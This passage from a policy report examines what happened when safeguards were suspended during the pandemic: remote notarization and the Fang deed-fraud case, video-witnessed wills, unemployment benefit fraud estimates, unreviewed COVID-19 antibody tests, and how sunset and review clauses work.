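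| Illinois | ID shown clearly on video | Kept at least 3 years | Both people in Illinois; signer shows every page |
| New Hampshire | Personal knowledge, two outside data checks or a credible witness | Kept for the notary's term of office | Signer sends the signed document to the notary |

Iowa, Louisiana and Maryland also required recordings. Arkansas allowed Skype, Zoom and FaceTime but limited who could act as notary, and Alabama accepted only lawyers and notaries working under them. Maryland rejected Zoom because of its security problems, according to JD Supra. Georgia's order was looser, and by Mayer Brown's summary the notary needed only a live video link.

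Recording was a new safeguard in most of these states, since an in-person notarization left at most a journal entry. So these states had replaced one set of checks with another. If forgery did not rise under Colorado's order, the recording, the ID check and the same-day copy may be why.

Private companies had their own checks. Mayer Brown warned mortgage lenders that some investors and other parties to a loan would not accept a remotely notarized document, and told them to ask the title insurer first. Title insurance pays a buyer or lender if someone else has a claim to the property, so insurers have their own reason to worry about forged deeds. Large mortgage transactions may have been hard to complete remotely without an insurer's approval, even where the governor had allowed remote notarization. A deed that transfers a house between relatives may never reach a lender or an insurer, so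 the notary's check matters more there.

### The impostor on the recording

Mohan Fang was out of the country when a woman impersonated her and sold her property in King County, Washington. The impersonator signed the deed over video before a Virginia notary. DLA Piper's *RON technology does not replace notarial duties* (2022) calls Fang's suit the first over a remote online notarization.

Fang accused the notary, the notary's employer and the title company of negligence. According to her complaint, the notary asked the impostor to hold her license up to the camera, but the image was too blurred to read. The notary allegedly never asked to see the back and ignored remarks that should have exposed the impostor. DLA Piper infers that Fang's lawyers took these details from the recording of the session. The court returned the title to Fang on January 6, 2022, and DLA Piper thinks the recording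 probably helped her win that ruling too. The negligence claims were still heading for trial when DLA Piper wrote about the case.

An in-person notarization would have left no such evidence, though a notary with the license in hand might have noticed that something was wrong. Virginia normally requires outside identity checks unless the notary knows the signer or a credible witness vouches for the signer, but the complaint doesn't say whether the impostor went through them. The checks failed if she passed them, but if the notary skipped them, the case shows only what happens when a notary doesn't follow the rules.

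The case also provides little evidence about the emergency suspensions, because Virginia had allowed remote notarization since 2011 and its notaries did not need a governor's order. DLA Piper found no earlier suit, which is mildly reassuring about the first ten years of the Virginia law. But most states had no such law before 2020, and victims who settle or never discover the fraud do not sue.

### Counting forged deeds

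Reiniger argues that remote notarization will deter real estate fraud because criminals don't want to be recorded. This is plausible, but his figures predate the pandemic. He cites 120 New York City investigations in 2014 and a 2018 grand jury report of 2,000 over four years. The second figure averages 500 a year, so the two sources may have counted different things. Federal prosecutors in California convicted one man who had sold or tried to sell 15 properties worth a total of $3.6 million.

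New York required personal appearance throughout those years, so the rule did not stop deed fraud. The counts don't measure how many other forgeries it prevented. To support his prediction, Reiniger would need to compare the rate of forgery among remote notarizations with the rate among similar documents notarized in person. Neither his article nor Silberstein's paper makes that comparison, and both writers have a professional interest in the answer. The Fang case is a single incident, so it can't be used to calculate a rate either.

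Title-insurance claims would be a better source, because insurers investigate losses and have to pay for them. But the claim records would need to show how the notary met the signer, and they would leave out uninsured owners. Police and prosecutors' figures have a similar problem if they group all forged deeds together, because personal appearance mainly protects against forgers who impersonate the owner, rather than those who copy a notary's seal or bribe a notary.

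Researchers also have to wait for thefts to be discovered, because a recording office generally registers a deed that looks correct without asking the owner whether they signed it. Thieves look for owners who are absent, elderly or dead. The owner of an empty lot might discover the theft only when they try to sell it, and the heirs of a dead owner may not know what they should have inherited. Some thefts are discovered sooner because the thief quickly sells to a buyer who moves in.

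This delay can make a recent suspension look harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals forge 100 deeds every year and victims discover 20% of the undiscovered forgeries each year. At the end of 2022, a researcher would count 59 forgeries from 2018, after four years of discovery, but only 36 from 2020, after two. Forgery would appear to have fallen by 39% even though it had not changed. Researchers can avoid this error by grouping forgeries by notarization date and comparing each year's deeds after the same length of time.

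States ended their emergency suspensions at different times, which allows some useful comparisons. *Remote Notarization Orders* (2022) lists state actions through that December, including when each suspension ended. Massachusetts let remote notarization lapse on June 18, 2021 and revived it on February 15, 2022. Maine's order expired in July 2021, almost two years before its permanent law was due to take effect. Connecticut's ended in February 2022 and Georgia's that April. If emergency video notarization made forgery easier, deeds signed in these states during the gaps should have been forged less often than deeds signed in states where the practice continued. A single state may have too few proven forgeries in eight months to show a difference, so researchers would probably need to pool data from several states.

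Some legislatures also retroactively protected documents that notaries had already handled by video. Michigan authorized remote notarizations performed from April 30 to December 31, 2020, two months past the end of the governor's order. Kansas declared that its emergency notarizations were as valid as if the signer had appeared in person. Such laws stop people from challenging a document merely because the notary used video, though they don't make a forged signature valid. They also lead to fewer disputes over whether notaries followed the emergency conditions, so court cases are a poorer guide to how many did.

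### Wills witnessed by video

In England and Wales, a person making a will must sign it, or confirm their signature, in front of two witnesses who are present at the same time. Each witness then signs in the presence of the will-maker. The witnesses don't have to be officials or check anyone's identity, but they can testify later about what they saw. The law cancels any gift in the will to a witness or a witness's spouse, which gives witnesses less reason to lie.

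Lockdown made it difficult to witness wills in person, particularly in hospitals and care homes. Brook (2021) describes the government's slow response in *Why video witnessing of wills could sound the death-knell for formalities*. Ministers announced that they would allow video witnessing on July 25, 2020, more than four months after lockdown began, and the order took effect on September 28. It covered wills made from January 31, 2020, including those already witnessed by video, but nobody could have known in April that it would. The order was due to expire on January 31, 2022.

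The suspension was narrow. All three people still had to sign the same paper document, so they had to send it to one another if they were in different places. That left time for someone to lose or alter the will, or for the will-maker to die before both witnesses had signed. A will-maker too ill to sign could ask someone else to sign, but that person had to be in the room. The government had considered electronic signatures and separate copies for each witness, but rejected both because of the risk of fraud or undue influence, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Wills Act 1837 (Electronic Communications) (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022).

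Professional bodies advised people to record the signing, but Brook points out that a recording can defeat a will as well as prove it. Courts normally presume that a will is valid if it looks properly signed and witnessed, and they need strong evidence to decide otherwise. A recording in which the picture freezes at the wrong moment could supply that evidence, even if nobody doubts what the dead person wanted. Judges in England and Wales cannot overlook a proven breach of the formalities.

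In January 2022 the ministry extended the order by two years. According to its memorandum, the instrument has no statutory review clause, and officials would monitor it through "ongoing engagement" with practitioners and the courts service. The ministry did not carry out a full impact assessment, because it expected few businesses to notice the change. Officials therefore did not have to collect evidence to help them decide what to do when the order expired.

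Today's Wills and Probate's *Video witnessing of wills "only a small proportion"* summarizes a Law Society survey of 722 practitioners. About 95% had drafted wills during the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021, but only 14% had used video witnessing. Of those who had, 59% reported a positive experience and 58% said they would use it again. With around 100 users, the survey is a fair guide to whether solicitors found the method workable, but those solicitors could hardly have known yet whether any of the wills were fraudulent.

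The government let the order expire on January 31, 2024. Which?'s *Witnessing of wills by video comes to an end* reports that a minister told Parliament the special circumstances behind the extension no longer applied. The Law Society's president said video witnessing added "a further level of risk" for solicitors to manage, and only half of members surveyed recently supported it. The ministry had reason to end the suspension once people could safely meet again, but it hadn't shown that video witnessing caused harm.

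A law firm claims in an article on Mondaq that remote witnessing is "undoubtedly" causing a surge in disputes over wills. It cites 390 High Court probate disputes in the first nine months of 2023, more than double the number in the same period of 2016. That total covers every kind of probate dispute, and the article also reports a rise of more than 140% over the previous decade, most of which came before anyone could witness a will by video. Few solicitors used remote witnessing even during the lockdowns, so it can't explain much of the increase.

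Two reported cases about pandemic wills are sometimes relevant to the debate but did not involve video. Gatehouse Chambers' *No line of sight* (2025) describes a will signed in a garden on April 25, 2020, so that everyone could keep their distance. A district judge held it invalid in the High Court case *Peter Coady v Gerard Coady* (2025), more than five years after the signing. Legal Futures' *Court upholds Covid will witnessed through car window* reports that a court upheld the will of a man who signed in his car while the witnesses watched through the glass.

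Even five years is a short time for problems with a will to emerge. The Law Commission, an independent body that advises on law reform, notes in *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) that nobody can prove a will until its maker has died, which may be decades later, and the maker can't then explain what happened. Problems with wills signed by video in 2020 could therefore still be coming to light in the 2040s. The Commission adds that forgery and fraud are not unusual and that the culprit is most often a relative, friend or carer. Such a person may well be in the house during a video call.

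The Commission nevertheless recommended bringing back video witnessing, but only for electronic wills. The will-maker would have to use a "reliable system" that links each signature to the person who made it, distinguishes the original from copies and prevents unauthorized changes. Here too, one safeguard would make up for loosening another. Patterson (2026), in *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law*, observes that the infrastructure the Commission specified doesn't exist yet. The Commission's standard excludes most of what people now call electronic signing, such as typing a name or pasting an image of a signature, and a file on a home computer would not be secure enough.

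The government was supposed to give a full response within a year, by May 2026. On June 30 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told the House of Commons that it would respond "in due course", according to Westminster Brief's *Modernising Wills* (2026). Until Parliament acts, witnesses have to be physically present.

### New South Wales keeps its scheme

New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, took the opposite course. Its regulations of April 2020, set to last six months, let people witness certain documents, including wills, over a live video link. Before they expired, the state moved the rules into its Electronic Transactions Act under the heading "Remote witnessing pilot scheme" and extended them to December 31, 2021, as an article on Mondaq explains. The NSW Parliament's *Electronic Transactions Amendment (Remote Witnessing) Act 2021* removed the word "pilot" from the heading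 and made the rules permanent a month before that date.

The state's attorney general, Mark Speakman, called the 18-month pilot a "successful trial period" and its provisions "effective and secure", according to Zhang (2021). In the statement Zhang quotes, he didn't say how many people had used the scheme or how many documents had been challenged. Eighteen months is long enough to learn whether lawyers and clients can manage the technology, but too short to learn much about forged wills, for the same reason as in England.

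### Where American law stands

By June 2022, according to DLA Piper, 39 states had passed permanent remote online notarization laws, up from 22 at the start of the pandemic. Senator Mark Warner's office says in *Warner, Cramer Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Authorize Remote Online Notarizations Nationwide* (2025) that nearly every state now allows some form of remote electronic notarization, but the rules still vary. A recording office may hesitate to accept a deed notarized in another state even if the notary followed that state's law.

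The bill, the SECURE Notarization Act, would authorize every notary in the country to work remotely. It would require them to record each session, and would require courts and other states to recognize the resulting notarizations. Senators first introduced a version in March 2020. The current House bill dates from March 2025 and the Senate bill from that May. Congress Docket (2025) lists no action on the Senate bill since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day, and wtfvote.us' *SECURE Notarization Act of 2025* (2025) shows the House bill at the same stage. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes one first.

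A national law would settle which documents are valid, but it could also weaken the rules in stricter states. Reiniger supports remote notarization but objected to the 2021 version of the bill. It was "technology neutral", meaning states could not require a particular technology, and he feared this would stop them from requiring digital certificates. Privacy groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed it, partly over how companies could share signers' personal data.

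### Fake video

In 2022, Reiniger could reasonably write that it is far harder to disguise a face than to forge a document. Software that puts one person's face on another during a live call has since made that argument much weaker. Research on forgeries committed in 2020 and 2021 will not settle how safe the same procedures are against criminals with better tools.

The emergency version is the most vulnerable to impostors, because the notary can check little besides a face and a license on the same screen. On a permanent platform, an impostor also has to get past the document analysis and the database questions. But those checks usually happen at the start, and the person who passes them may not be the one who signs. *Secured Signing adds continuous identity checks to remote notarization* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that one vendor now compares the signer's face repeatedly during the session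 and looks for signs of fake video. This closes that gap, although the detection software will have to keep up with the fakes.

Fake video also makes the recording less reliable as evidence, and the recording is the main advantage remote notarization has over in-person notarization. Fang could use hers because it showed another woman. If the impostor had used fake video to look like Fang, the recording would have seemed to prove that Fang had sold her own land, and she might have been worse off than with no recording.

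This strengthens the case for personal appearance, at least for deeds and other documents that can cause someone to lose a home. States could also rely more on checks that don't depend on seeing a face on a screen. Virginia's list of acceptable evidence already includes one, in which signers prove their identity in person before a later remote notarization. Recording offices could alert owners whenever someone files a deed to their property, using contact details the owners registered earlier. An alert would reach the owner even if the forger had copied a seal and never met a notary.

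## Unchecked benefit claims and unreviewed antibody tests

In 2020, states paid a new unemployment benefit on the applicant's word, and the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests that nobody in government had reviewed. A forged will may take decades to come to light, but auditors and laboratory scientists could measure the damage from these two missing checks much sooner.

### A benefit paid on trust

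Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) in March 2020 as part of the CARES Act, its main pandemic relief law. The program paid up to 39 weeks of benefits to self-employed people and others who could not get regular unemployment insurance. Applicants self-certified that they were out of work because of COVID-19. For the first nine months, they did not have to verify their identity, according to Federal News Network.

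Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) as a new program without the usual checks, so it was not a suspension of existing rules. In regular unemployment insurance, employers report wages to the state, and the state notifies the former employer when someone files a claim. If a thief files in the name of someone who still has a job, that person's employer may object. PUA covered self-employed people, who have no employer, so states often had no second record to compare with the application.

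An older program, Disaster Unemployment Assistance, also initially accepts applicants' own statements, but people who then fail to document their work lose the benefit. The CARES Act had no rule for PUA applicants who sent no documents. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General argued in a memo that the disaster rule should apply, and that states could follow it and still pay people without a waiting period. States could have paid first and asked for proof afterward. The Department of Labor replied that it shared the concern about fraud, but Congress did not require documents until December.

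Self-certification was meant to speed up payments. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2022) told Congress that states still took an average of 38 days after the CARES Act passed to make their first PUA payment. They had to set up a new program first, so not requiring documents probably saved less time than lawmakers had hoped.

### Estimating the fraud

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion from all unemployment programs between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the roughly $900 billion paid. The auditors reviewed a sample of payments and matched it to other federal databases. They used statistical methods, including a model of claims and economic conditions, to estimate fraud in the programs as a whole.

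The Labor Department objected to the sampling and said that this method "likely overestimates the level of fraud," according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The department did not dispute that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic. GAO stood by its range, which is based on a 95% confidence interval. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for honest claims that auditors mistake for fraud, although GAO used several data sources to limit such mistakes.

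Earlier official estimates were lower. For its first estimate, GAO took the low end of the Labor Department's estimated 2021 fraud rate for regular unemployment insurance and applied it to pandemic benefits. RealClearPolicy (2023) dates that estimate to December 2022 and gives another that the Labor Department's inspector general published two months later.

| Source of figure | What it counts | Amount |
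|---|---|---|
| State reports, March 2020 to March 2023 | Overpayments that states had identified as fraud | $5.3 billion |
| GAO, December 2022 | Regular program's fraud rate applied to pandemic benefits | Over $60 billion |
| Labor Department's inspector general, February 2023 | Money likely paid to fraudsters | Over $76 billion |
| GAO, September 2023 | Sampled payments plus a statistical model | $100 billion to $135 billion |

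The states' figure is so low because it includes only the fraud they had found. GAO's latest estimate is 19 to 25 times as high. States had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, or about 1% of what GAO estimates was stolen. The inspector general's investigations had led to more than 1,200 indictments or initial charges by January 2023, but as with the stimulant pills from Done Global, prosecutors brought charges after the loss had occurred.

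Some much larger figures describe improper payments, which include honest mistakes and payments to people who could not prove they qualified, so quoting them as theft overstates the amount stolen. The Labor Department estimated that nearly 36% of PUA spending was improper, but warned that its analysis "does not isolate fraud", MeriTalk reports. AEI, a conservative think tank, cites estimates for all unemployment programs that range from the low official figure of $191 billion to $400 billion from private experts.

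### After Congress required documents

Congress extended PUA in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, as Whittaker notes in *Unemployment Insurance*. The same law, passed in December 2020, also tightened the program. New applicants had 21 days to document that they had been working or had been about to start, and people already receiving benefits generally had 90 days. States also had to verify applicants' identities. By then, the Labor Department had paid out $131 billion, according to MeriTalk.

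A drop in claims after such a change does not measure how much fraud the check stopped, because honest people also give up or lack the right papers. Around the end of 2020, California halted payments on about 1.1 million unemployment claims it suspected were fraudulent. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers, later reported that about 600,000 of them were legitimate. Counting every halted claim as fraud would therefore have given more than twice the true number. Some of the other 500,000 may also have come from honest people who never managed to prove who they were.

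The delays came when many claimants had no other income. There seems to be no national count of honest applicants whom the new checks delayed or excluded, so nobody can weigh the full harm from the checks against the money they saved. GAO reports that the Labor Department allocated about $1.4 billion in grants to help states improve their systems, including fraud detection and faster payment. Officials in some states said they had spent the money on verification software.

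### How much of the fraud the missing check explains

GAO's total is much larger than the amount that PUA's missing document check added, because it includes regular unemployment insurance, which had its usual checks on past wages, and covers more than two years after Congress added the document requirement to PUA.

Some thieves would also have passed the check, because a person using a stolen identity can forge a tax form or an invoice, and an overworked clerk may accept it. States were handling record numbers of claims, and GAO says the surge in demand and the rush to start new programs raised the risk of fraud. Federal supplements to the ordinary benefit also made each successful fraud more profitable.

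A crude calculation from GAO's first estimate suggests that fraudsters would have taken at least $60 billion even if pandemic benefits had lost money only at the regular program's rate. Subtracting that from the later range leaves $40 billion to $75 billion. This remainder reflects everything that made the pandemic programs more vulnerable, including the lack of identity checks, and it would be smaller if the regular program's true rate was above the low end that GAO used.

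A difference-in-differences study of fraud rates in PUA and regular unemployment insurance would give a better estimate, though researchers would have to allow for thieves who switched from one program to the other. The Labor Department's 36% figure can't be used for this because it averages the months when applicants self-certified with the months when they had to send documents.

GAO's estimate is still large enough that the missing checks probably mattered. According to AEI, state agencies running PUA told auditors that self-certification was the program's greatest fraud vulnerability. The evidence supports a loss of tens of billions of dollars from weak checks in general, but it doesn't show how much of that a document requirement alone would have prevented.

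### Antibody tests without review

The FDA case was a true suspension, through enforcement discretion. An antibody test checks blood for signs that the immune system has fought a virus. It can show that someone was probably infected in the past, but it can't reliably diagnose a current infection. Companies normally need FDA clearance or approval before selling a medical test. In an emergency, the agency can authorize one on weaker evidence if it is reasonable to believe the test may work.

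On March 16, 2020, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without even that authorization. Companies had to check a test's accuracy themselves, notify the agency, and state that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that it should not be used alone for diagnosis. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, by senior FDA officials Shah and Shuren, defends the original decision. It explains that researchers needed the tests to learn how far the virus had spread and whether antibodies gave immunity, and that the agency wanted to save its reviewers' time for tests that could diagnose patients.

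The FDA kept one substitute safeguard by limiting the unreviewed tests to laboratories certified for complex work. Shah and Shuren report that several laboratories ran their own checks and used only the tests that passed. But some companies promoted their products for home use or diagnosis, or falsely claimed FDA approval.

Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, according to Fierce Biotech. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) reports that 164 commercial tests were on the market under the policy by the end of April. The FDA had authorized only 12 antibody tests by May 4, when it reversed the policy and gave manufacturers ten business days to request authorization and submit their data. They could keep selling while they waited for a decision.

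### What the government laboratories found

In April 2020 the FDA arranged for the National Cancer Institute to evaluate antibody tests. Scientists there generally ran each test on 30 blood samples that contained antibodies to the virus and 80 that did not. The 80 samples came from before 2020, so any positive result from them had to be wrong.

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with antibodies who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without antibodies who test negative. The table gives six results published by the FDA. The fourth column is the chance that a positive result would be correct if 5% of the people tested had antibodies.

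| Manufacturer | Positive samples detected | Negative samples cleared | Chance a positive is correct | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott (Architect i1000) | 27 of 30 | 80 of 80 | 100% | Authorized |
| CTK Biotech | 30 of 30 | 79 of 80 | 80.8% | Removed from FDA's list |
| Jiangsu Dablood | 30 of 30 | 65 of 80 | 21.9% | Removed from FDA's list |
| Chembio | 23 of 28 | 65 of 80 | 18.7% | Authorization revoked |
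| Guangzhou Fenghua | 24 of 30 | 50 of 80 | 10.1% | Removed from FDA's list |
| Nantong Egens | 23 of 30 | 40 of 80 | 7.5% | Removed from FDA's list |

The Nantong Egens test wrongly found antibodies in half of the samples that had none. A person who tested positive would have had a 7.5% chance of having antibodies, hardly more than the 5% before the test.

By early 2021, the FDA had found inadequate performance data for two-thirds of the antibody tests that the institute had evaluated as part of authorization requests. The share among all tests on the market may have been different, because the institute did not choose products at random and some of those it evaluated had never been on sale in the United States.

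GAO reports that the FDA had taken 268 commercial antibody tests off its list by July 30, 2021. That figure doesn't count only bad tests, because the agency also removed tests whose companies failed to request authorization in time. It removed CTK Biotech's test even though the product had done well in the laboratory. Review can fail too, since the FDA authorized Chembio's test and later withdrew permission.

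The laboratory also tested few samples. By the rule of three, Abbott's perfect score on the 80 negative samples is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 3.75%. The FDA's interval for the chance that a positive Abbott result is correct runs from 46% to 100%. The samples were selected and frozen, so a test could do worse on a finger-prick of blood in a clinic. Results as poor as Nantong Egens' are much less doubtful, because a good test could not plausibly make 40 errors in 80 by chance.

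### When most positives are false

In May 2020 the FDA recommended that antibody tests have at least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Even if a test meets both standards, most of its positive results can be false.

Suppose 10,000 people take such a test and 5% of them have antibodies.

| | Have antibodies | Do not have antibodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 450 | 475 | 925 |
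| Test negative | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The test finds 90% of the 500 people with antibodies, which is 450. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 people without them, which is 475. So only 450 of the 925 positives, or 48.6%, are correct. With p for the share of people who have antibodies, the general formula is:

Chance a positive is correct = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

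False positives outnumber true ones on this test whenever fewer than about 5.3% of the people tested have antibodies. If 30% had antibodies, the same test would give 2,700 true positives and 350 false ones, so about 89% of positives would be correct. The share is higher because more people have antibodies to detect and fewer people without them can be flagged by mistake.

Shah and Shuren suggest that some people may need a second test. If the 925 people who tested positive took a different, equally accurate test, about 405 of the 450 true positives would test positive again, but only about 24 of the 475 false positives would. Roughly 94% of the double positives would be correct. This works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests react to the same harmless substance in someone's blood, both will give a false positive.

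A false positive could lead someone to believe they were immune and stop taking precautions. GAO found that the FDA did not track how many tests companies sold or laboratories used, so nobody can say how many people caught or spread the virus because of false positives. The evaluations therefore measured the quality of the tests but not their effect on illness.

### What FDA officials concluded

In a 2021 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who led the FDA's work on medical devices and diagnostic tests, called the policy "flawed" and wrote that, with hindsight, "we would not have permitted serology [antibody] tests to be marketed without FDA review". Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* reprints excerpts from the article. By February 2021 the FDA had sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on a list that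 lets border officials detain their products.

Regulators have an interest in arguing for regulation, but Shuren and Stenzel were criticizing their own decision, and the laboratory results support them. They also attributed part of the problem to officials who had promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy, MedTech Dive reports. Demand would have attracted bad products anyway, but the policy let companies sell them openly.

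Their most practical recommendation was to set up, before the next outbreak, government laboratories that can evaluate tests. In 2020 the institute started its work only after the market had opened, and by May 4 it had shared data on just 13 test kits with the FDA. If the laboratories were ready, the FDA could speed up its review instead of dropping it.

Review can also delay testing, as the FDA had just seen with diagnostic tests. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, many laboratories could not use the first federal COVID-19 test for weeks, while no other test had authorization. Two industry groups told GAO that the authorization process may have held back testing when the country needed it most. As requests piled up, the average review time for all COVID-19 tests grew from 3 days in March 2020 to 65 days in December 2021. Restoring review also did not quickly remove unreviewed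 tests from the market. One commercial antibody test stayed on the FDA's list for 359 days before the agency refused to authorize it.

### Why the damage showed

In both cases, investigators could look for errors without waiting for a victim to complain. GAO could compare a payment with other government records, and the cancer institute knew which blood samples contained antibodies. Investigators of stolen deeds or leaked video visits rarely have such a reference to check against, so a similar amount of harm could go unnoticed in those cases.

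Offenders could also act quickly and from a distance. Someone with a list of stolen names could apply for benefits in several states from one computer, without renting an office or persuading a professional to cooperate. An antibody test maker needed only a product and a notice to the FDA. Done Global, which needed prescribers and pharmacies, took years to grow. The number of antibody tests on the market rose from almost none to 164 in about six weeks, fast enough for a before-and-after comparison to show the change.

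Few other safeguards made up for the missing checks. A pharmacist can question a prescription, and a title insurer can refuse a deed, but a state agency might pay a PUA claim without anyone outside the agency seeing it. Antibody tests were limited to certified laboratories, but sellers could ignore that limit until the FDA caught them.

On the same day in March 2020, the FDA also let makers of commercial diagnostic tests start selling before review, but required them to request authorization within 15 business days. Few used this option, and most waited for authorization. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not establish why, but one company that sold its test early reported that insurers would not pay for it until it was authorized. Makers of authorized tests also qualified for protection from some lawsuits. These incentives may have acted as substitute safeguards by giving companies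 a reason to seek review even though the FDA did not require it before sale.

The contrast is imperfect, because the two kinds of test had different uses and buyers. Diagnostic tests that laboratories developed for their own use also show that an incentive to seek review does not guarantee quality. Qualified laboratories could begin using these tests before the FDA had examined them. Many of the developers were trying to make a good test, but when the agency analyzed 125 of their requests for authorization, it found design or validation problems in 82. It worked with the laboratories to correct the problems and rejected several of the tests.

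## How expiry dates and required reviews work

The FDA ended its antibody test policy after seven weeks because officials saw that it had let bad products onto the market. Few other 2020 suspensions ended that way. Most lasted until a date or event that officials had chosen at the start, regardless of what happened in the meantime.

A sunset clause ends a rule or suspension on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. A review clause requires someone to evaluate a rule or suspension by a set date. Lawmakers can use either alone, as ministers in England did when they gave the rule allowing video-witnessed wills an expiry date but no statutory review.

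### The parts and how they fail

*Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) gives a simple example of a legal experiment. A government lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends, on certain highways and for a fixed period. It then compares traffic flow and air quality on those highways with highways where the limit did not change.

Before a trial of a higher limit starts, lawmakers have to decide how long it will last and which limit applies afterward if nobody acts. They also need to say who must record traffic and pollution, who will analyze the records, what result would justify keeping the higher limit, and who makes the final decision.

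A suspension can end for reasons unrelated to its results, as when a budget dispute cut off Medicare's telehealth waiver in autumn 2025. It can also expire before any harm has had time to appear. But an expiry date can also be too distant. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that interest groups will at first treat a law with ten years to run as permanent.

The evaluator may have nothing to evaluate if no one is required to collect data. When OCR stopped penalizing clinics that failed to report leaks from video visits, it gave up records it would have needed to judge the suspension. Data collection also has to start before the suspension.

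Even a good evaluator can report too late. Congress renewed the telehealth waiver before receiving the study it had ordered from MedPAC. French authorities often acted before evaluations were done, too. In 2019 the Council of State, which advises the French government on legislation, examined two decades of legal experiments. Ranchordás reports that it found contradictory aims, badly chosen samples and measures that authorities had extended to everyone before evaluating them. Some so-called experiments existed only to support decisions officials had already made.

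The test for keeping a measure should therefore be published before the results. France's Constitutional Council required something close to this in 1993, when it held that a law creating an experiment must define how the evaluation will lead to keeping, changing, extending or dropping the measure. England's ministers had set no such test for video-witnessed wills, so they could end the practice without showing that it had done any harm.

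Finally, the people with the power to decide may not use it. The default then decides for them.

### Two opposite defaults

A permanent law continues until someone repeals it, while a temporary one ends unless someone renews it. Gersen argues that this is the only formal difference between them, but that it matters a great deal because passing legislation is so hard. A sunset clause can therefore weaken or protect a safeguard, depending on whether it applies to the safeguard or to its suspension.

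| | Sunset clause on a rule | Sunset clause on a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The safeguard ends | The safeguard returns |
| Who has to make the case | People who want to keep the safeguard | People who want to keep it off |
| Who gains from delay | Firms that find the rule costly | People worried about the harm, and firms the rule shields from competitors |
| Effect of missing data | Helps those who want the safeguard gone | Helps those who want it back |

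In the last row, each side has a reason to obstruct the review. If a safeguard will expire unless its supporters can prove it works, the firms it regulates benefit from withholding their records of harm. An agency that disliked a suspension from the start can let it lapse by never studying it.

The two mistakes also harm different people. Someone may lose a house to a forged deed after a useful safeguard lapses, and not discover it for years. When a useless safeguard returns, patients may give up on treatment because the clinic is too far away, and no agency counts them. Neither default is always the cautious one, but lawmakers can choose between them based on which mistake would be harder to undo.

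An expiry date is often a weaker limit on a suspension than it looks. The DEA extended its controlled-drug suspension four times, largely because so many patients had come to rely on it. An official who lets such a suspension expire gets the blame, but risks very little by extending it briefly. Delay therefore benefits the people who want the safeguard to stay off, even though the law formally puts the burden of proof on them.

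### The case for laws that expire

The argument for temporary laws is older than the United States government. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit by arguing that Congress would have to debate the army again at least that often, which would give opponents a regular chance to warn the public. Thomas Jefferson went much further and proposed that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that each expiry would bring lobbying and instability.

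Gersen offers a modern version of Hamilton's argument. Lawmakers know more at the second vote than at the first, so a temporary law helps them correct mistakes when they started with poor information. Temporary laws also suit newly recognized dangers, which people tend to overestimate, because Congress can respond to public alarm and decide on a permanent policy once the alarm has faded. Lobbyists who expect to return for a renewal also have more reason to tell the truth, since lawmakers can punish them later for misleading claims.

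All of these benefits depend on lawmakers taking the second vote seriously. Gersen concedes that lawmakers might examine a measure less carefully because it is temporary, and that better information would then help little.

The lobbying problem can be shown with some arithmetic that Gersen sketches. Suppose that a suspension is worth v a year to a telehealth company, and that the company values each year's gain at a fraction δ of the year before. If the suspension is permanent, its total value today is:

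v + δv + δ²v + … = v / (1 − δ)

If v is $1 million and δ is 0.9, that comes to $10 million. A three-year suspension is worth $2.71 million ($1 million + $0.9 million + $0.81 million), so the company should be willing to spend much less to get it. But if lawmakers renew it every three years forever, the company still receives the full $10 million. It also has to ask for each renewal, which gives lawmakers another chance to seek its support. Gersen notes that a series of short deals could therefore be worth more to lawmakers than one permanent deal.

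*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) is more pessimistic about temporary laws, arguing that they harm the political process and tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The Medicare waiver fits that argument. Congress renewed it for three months, then for six, without learning much new about telehealth in between.

The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a proposal by scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to make major laws lapse unless Congress reauthorizes them. They expect the threat of a lapse to make Congress update old statutes. The Medicare lapse suggests a risk in this plan, since Congress let that deadline pass and patients lost appointments.

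Ranchordás supports temporary rules for new technologies, but she thinks regulators sometimes need to wait instead. In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, she proposes "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule until regulators know more about a product or companies start selling it widely. She objects to many legal experiments because the word "experiment" can make a political decision look scientific. A measure with an expiry date is an experiment only if somebody also plans a comparison.

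### What state sunset laws achieved

American states tried sunset clauses on a large scale in the 1970s. Campaigners against bureaucracy, including the group Common Cause, wanted legislatures to review agencies regularly and close any that weren't needed. The first state passed a sunset law in 1976, and half the states eventually had one.

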